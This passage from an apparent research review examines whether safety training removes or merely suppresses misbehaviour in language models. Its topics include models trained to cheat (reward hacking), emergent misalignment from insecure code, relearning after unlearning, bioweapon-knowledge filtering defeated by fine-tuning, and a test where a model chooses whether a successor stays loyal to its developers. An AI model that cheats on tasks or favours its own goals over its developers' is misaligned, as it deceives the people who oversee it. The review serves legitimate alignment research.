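Qwen3-4B models repaired with PEARL and with supervised fine-tuning both cheated about 7.5% of the time after retraining on 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000, the supervised fine-tuning model cheated less. He et al. suggest that supervised fine-tuning works better when the trigger is known and the training examples can target it directly. This doesn't explain why the same examples gave less protection on GPT-OSS-20B. After retraining on the reasoning problems, Qwen cheated about 4% to 5% of the time with every repair method, including GRPO,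 which had not suppressed the cheating at all.

For the insecure-code fault, the table shows the rate of misaligned answers after training on increasing amounts of insecure code. The row labeled "Base" rises from 1.5% to 26.5%, close to the faulty model's 29.5%, so it appears to be the original model learning from the insecure code for the first time. GRPO and PEARL here began with one pass of supervised fine-tuning.

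| Model or method | Before retraining | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Fine-tuning on secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on safety answers | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Recovery training | 1.6% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

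The paper describes suppression by supervised fine-tuning as fragile because misalignment climbs back to 14.8% after retraining on insecure code. But all the repaired models in this table became misaligned more slowly than the original model, which had never seen that code, so their relapse is not evidence that the fault survived. Their slower relapse doesn't prove that the fault was removed either, because the safety answers may have added resistance that the original model lacked. Training the original model on the same 500 safety answers and then on the insecure code would help settle this.

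PEARL kept its advantage in several checks. GPT-4o-mini provided PEARL's reward and also judged the test answers, so the team repeated the judging with three other models. These rated at most 1.4% of PEARL's answers misaligned at any stage, compared with 13% to 17% of the answers from supervised fine-tuning after 18,000 examples. PEARL also samples three times as many replies per prompt as standard GRPO. When the team sampled as many for GRPO and skipped the initial fine-tuning for both methods, misalignment after 18,000 examples was 1.5% for GRPO and 0.1% for PEARL. Much of GRPO's disadvantage in the table therefore comes from fewer samples and the initial fine-tuning.

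Retraining on reasoning problems did not bring the misalignment back. When the model had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on the safety answers, this retraining reduced misalignment from 3.6% to 0.9%. Ordinary further training can therefore weaken one suppression and strengthen another.

In an earlier stage of this research, supervised fine-tuning suppressed trained cheating by 83% on average, while two reinforcement learning methods suppressed it by 13% and DPO failed in eight of nine settings. The earlier models had learned to cheat nearly every time, so reinforcement learning often had no honest samples to reward. The newer models cheat about 70% of the time, which leaves more honest samples to reward.

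The researchers had also concluded that supervised fine-tuning erased the cheating, because the repaired models cheated no more than models never trained to cheat. But default rates of cheating can match even when the models' weights differ. The retraining data contained no cheating, and retraining on it generally reduced cheating further, so it could not show how quickly a repaired model would relearn to cheat. The later tests, which retrained models on examples of cheating, are harder to pass, and the best repair method in those tests depended on the model and the fault.

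### A pull toward the pretraining data

Retraining may undo suppression because pretraining uses far more data than any later stage. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call the resulting tendency to go back elasticity. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. A small amount of new training data then disturbs how well the model compresses its earlier data. Up to a constant factor, their theorem gives

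loss of fit to alignment data / loss of fit to pretraining data ≈ size of pretraining data / size of alignment data

If the pretraining data is a million times larger than the alignment data, training on new data damages the fit to the alignment data about a million times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more under the same force.

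The theorem makes a particular assumption about how often different texts occur in each dataset, and it assumes that the model trained on all the data together. In practice, developers train in stages, and a few thousand late examples can change behavior dramatically, as emergent misalignment shows. The ratio is therefore a poor forecast for any particular model.

Ji and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning three Llama models on each of three datasets, saving a copy after each third of the data, and collecting replies from the copies. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' replies, and later copies on earlier copies' replies. Training loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when later copies were trained on earlier copies' replies. The smallest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229.

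A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean the model is easier to return to its earlier state. Loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so if the earlier copies produce more predictable replies, training on those replies will give a lower loss whether the model is moving forward or back. Comparing each loss with the lowest achievable on the same replies would remove the effect of predictability.

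In the other test, the team trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the first kind of example started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then leveled off, which the team takes as a sign that the models were near their pretraining distribution. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

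This result is harder to explain as simple relearning, because all the models received the same bad examples. But the models may not have returned to the pretraining distribution. A base model writes both positive and negative reviews, so training on negative ones can make a model more negative than the base model. Measuring how far the trained models' outputs are from the base model's would show whether they returned to that distribution.

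*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to single examples, proposing that reversion comes mainly from those that differ most from what the aligned model would predict. The training method also matters. PEARL kept misalignment below 2% on average with only 500 safety prompts. If pretraining does pull a model back, a developer can also try to weaken the pull by moving the suppressed behavior into a new network or changing the pretraining data.

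### Distilling a suppressed model into a new network

The clearest use of a fresh-model control is in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025). They pretrained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly, so its outputs no longer showed any ability in Korean.

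Next, they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. They also trained a randomly initialized network to match the oracle, and this network learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The same pattern appeared with arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

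The three models gave nearly the same outputs, but the fast learner had started from different weights than the others. This is strong evidence that the bilingual model had kept something of its Korean. It also shows that matching outputs can't prove removal, even when they match on the forgotten material as well as on everything else.

Developers already use distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, to make smaller, cheaper models. The team therefore tried a practical version that needs no oracle. They suppressed a skill with one of three standard unlearning methods, then distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialized network. This network learns only from the suppressed model's outputs, which contain little of the skill. In retraining, the new network relearned the skill much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases nearly as slowly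 as a model pretrained without it.

How well the first step, unlearning, works still affects the results of distillation. In arithmetic, one unlearning method left the model with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and 62% on the skills it was supposed to keep. Another method left 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on the other skills, and distillation from that model worked better.

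Training a new network is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the suppressed network and repairing it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

A method called UNDO damages a network's weights by shrinking them and adding random noise, then repairs the network with more training. The setting α controls how much the weights shrink, and β scales the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, at α = 0.6 each weight shrinks to 40% of its value before UNDO adds noise, and with both α and β at 1 the network starts again from random weights. More damage made relearning slower but required more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computing as that retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

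The results were weaker on an existing model, Gemma 2 2B, from which the team tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Other methods struck a similar balance between slowing relearning and preserving general knowledge. The team attributes the lower MMLU score to limited repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

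### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing texts on potentially dangerous biology from the training data for some of them. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. The stronger filter removed all of these, while a milder version used a small classifier to keep some of them in the final stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

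They tested the models with harmless questions whose correct answers indicate knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Multiple-choice tests can overstate such knowledge (always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set), so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also scored each answer without showing the alternatives, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

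The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo earlier methods applied after pretraining. A filtered model never learned the material, so its slow progress shows how much training the knowledge normally takes. Models that recover it in a few hundred steps must have kept much of it.

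The team also retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' biology scores stayed the same. But circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working. The articles are unlikely to have taught the models the specialized answers, so this is further evidence that circuit breaking had only suppressed them.

When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well, whereas models with circuit breaking often failed to. Combining the two methods gave the broadest protection, but fine-tuning a model and also supplying a passage defeated every defense. Adding false documents about the dangerous topics did no better than filtering alone.

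The filter works only for a subject the developer chose before pretraining, and it works best for knowledge a model can't easily reconstruct from other material. A tendency such as flattery or cheating may need no specialized information, and the ease of causing emergent misalignment suggests that ordinary models already have most of what broad misbehavior requires. The results on Korean, arithmetic and biology therefore don't show that distillation or filtering would remove a tendency. A distilled model might also copy a bad tendency if the suppressed model still showed it on some of the distillation texts.

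### Pretraining on texts about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns how an AI behaves from what its pretraining texts say about AI. They trained the same kind of 6.9-billion-parameter model on the same web data after removing most discussion of AI, adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, or adding documents about AI that behaves well. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

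In the test, the model was told that it was an AI and had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in each of 4,174 situations. In one, it chooses whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or to the current model's. The added documents covered situations based on articles, while questions based on textbooks tested whether the effect carried over to other situations. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

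| Pretraining data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Texts about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Texts about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Part of the difference remained after the models received the same post-training on conversations and preferences. With a system prompt for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained with good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time on the questions from articles, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

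Tice and colleagues call this changing the "alignment prior", by which they mean the model's behavior when it plays a particular character, here an AI assistant. In sampling terms, that is a conditional rate. Their test doesn't measure how often misaligned AI would appear in text the model writes without a prompt. The documents often describe an AI that considers a bad action and rejects it, so the model still learns what the bad action is.

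The method doesn't require pretraining from scratch. When the team added the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by two to four percentage points. Some individual scores fell further, including two that dropped 11 points when the documents were added throughout pretraining. The team did only one training run per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

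The good examples did not protect the model from emergent misalignment after later training on narrow bad data. A better starting tendency can therefore persist through ordinary post-training and still give no protection against this kind of fine-tuning. The model was also tested only on choices between two written options, which may not predict what a more capable model would do in a long task.

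### When some bad data helps

Tice and colleagues also discuss a 2025 argument by Li and colleagues that some toxic text in pretraining can make later suppression more effective. A model that has seen such text can learn to represent toxicity more clearly, which gives post-training a more distinct target. Filtering out all toxic text might leave the model worse at recognizing what to avoid.

One of their own results fits this argument. After post-training, the model trained with added texts about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary data, although it had chosen them more often before. But when the team added such texts later in training, the extra misalignment could persist after post-training. The timing seems to matter, but we can't tell why from a single run per condition.

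The argument is consistent with the results on dangerous biology. A model can refuse to help with a weapon without knowing the laboratory details, but it may need to know what an insult is to avoid writing one. Leaving material out of the training data can remove most of an ability that depends on knowledge, but if the aim is to remove a tendency, it may leave the ability largely intact and make the behavior harder to target.

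### The order of the pretraining data

The timing of bad examples can matter even when their total number stays the same. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) first studied this with small transformers that had to copy either the first or the last letter of a string, depending on earlier examples. One training schedule mixed the two tasks equally throughout, while the other began with 90% of examples from one task and gradually moved to an equal mix.

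The team then trained the models to refuse one task and continue doing the other. Models from the equal schedule often refused both, especially early in training, while models from the gradual schedule learned to refuse one and still do the other. The effect of deleting the second attention layer partly explains this difference. In models from the equal schedule, the deletion reduced accuracy on the two tasks to 51.9% and 42.9%. In models from the gradual schedule, accuracy fell to 2.1% on one task and stayed at 99.1% on the other, so refusal training could affect one task without disrupting the other.

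A second experiment measured suppression both with and without prompts. The models learned an artificial language of short personal profiles with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". Some training sentences broke the rules. Their share stayed at 40% in the balanced schedule and rose from 5% to 80% in the other, but the total number of rule-breaking sentences was the same. The team then fine-tuned all the models on sentences that followed the rules.

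They sampled 500 free sentences from each model and measured how often these broke a rule. After fine-tuning, the rate was close to zero and almost the same for both schedules. They also used 250 prompts that set up a rule and stopped just before the word it governed. On these prompts, models from the balanced schedule gave a clearly higher probability to words that broke the rule.

This fine-tuning used whole sentences, so it trained both what the models write freely and how they complete a prompt. Free sampling still didn't reveal the difference, possibly because it rarely produces the situations in which a model fails, whereas each of the 250 prompts sets up a rule that the model could break.

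Bruijns and colleagues traced the stronger rule-following to the first layer, where models from the changing schedule relied more on the word that activates a rule. These models had seen mostly bad sentences just before fine-tuning, so recent exposure to bad data did not make them harder to correct. But the models and language are very small. Nobody yet knows whether ordering the data would have the same effect in a large language model, where thousands of tasks overlap and developers can't easily label every violation.
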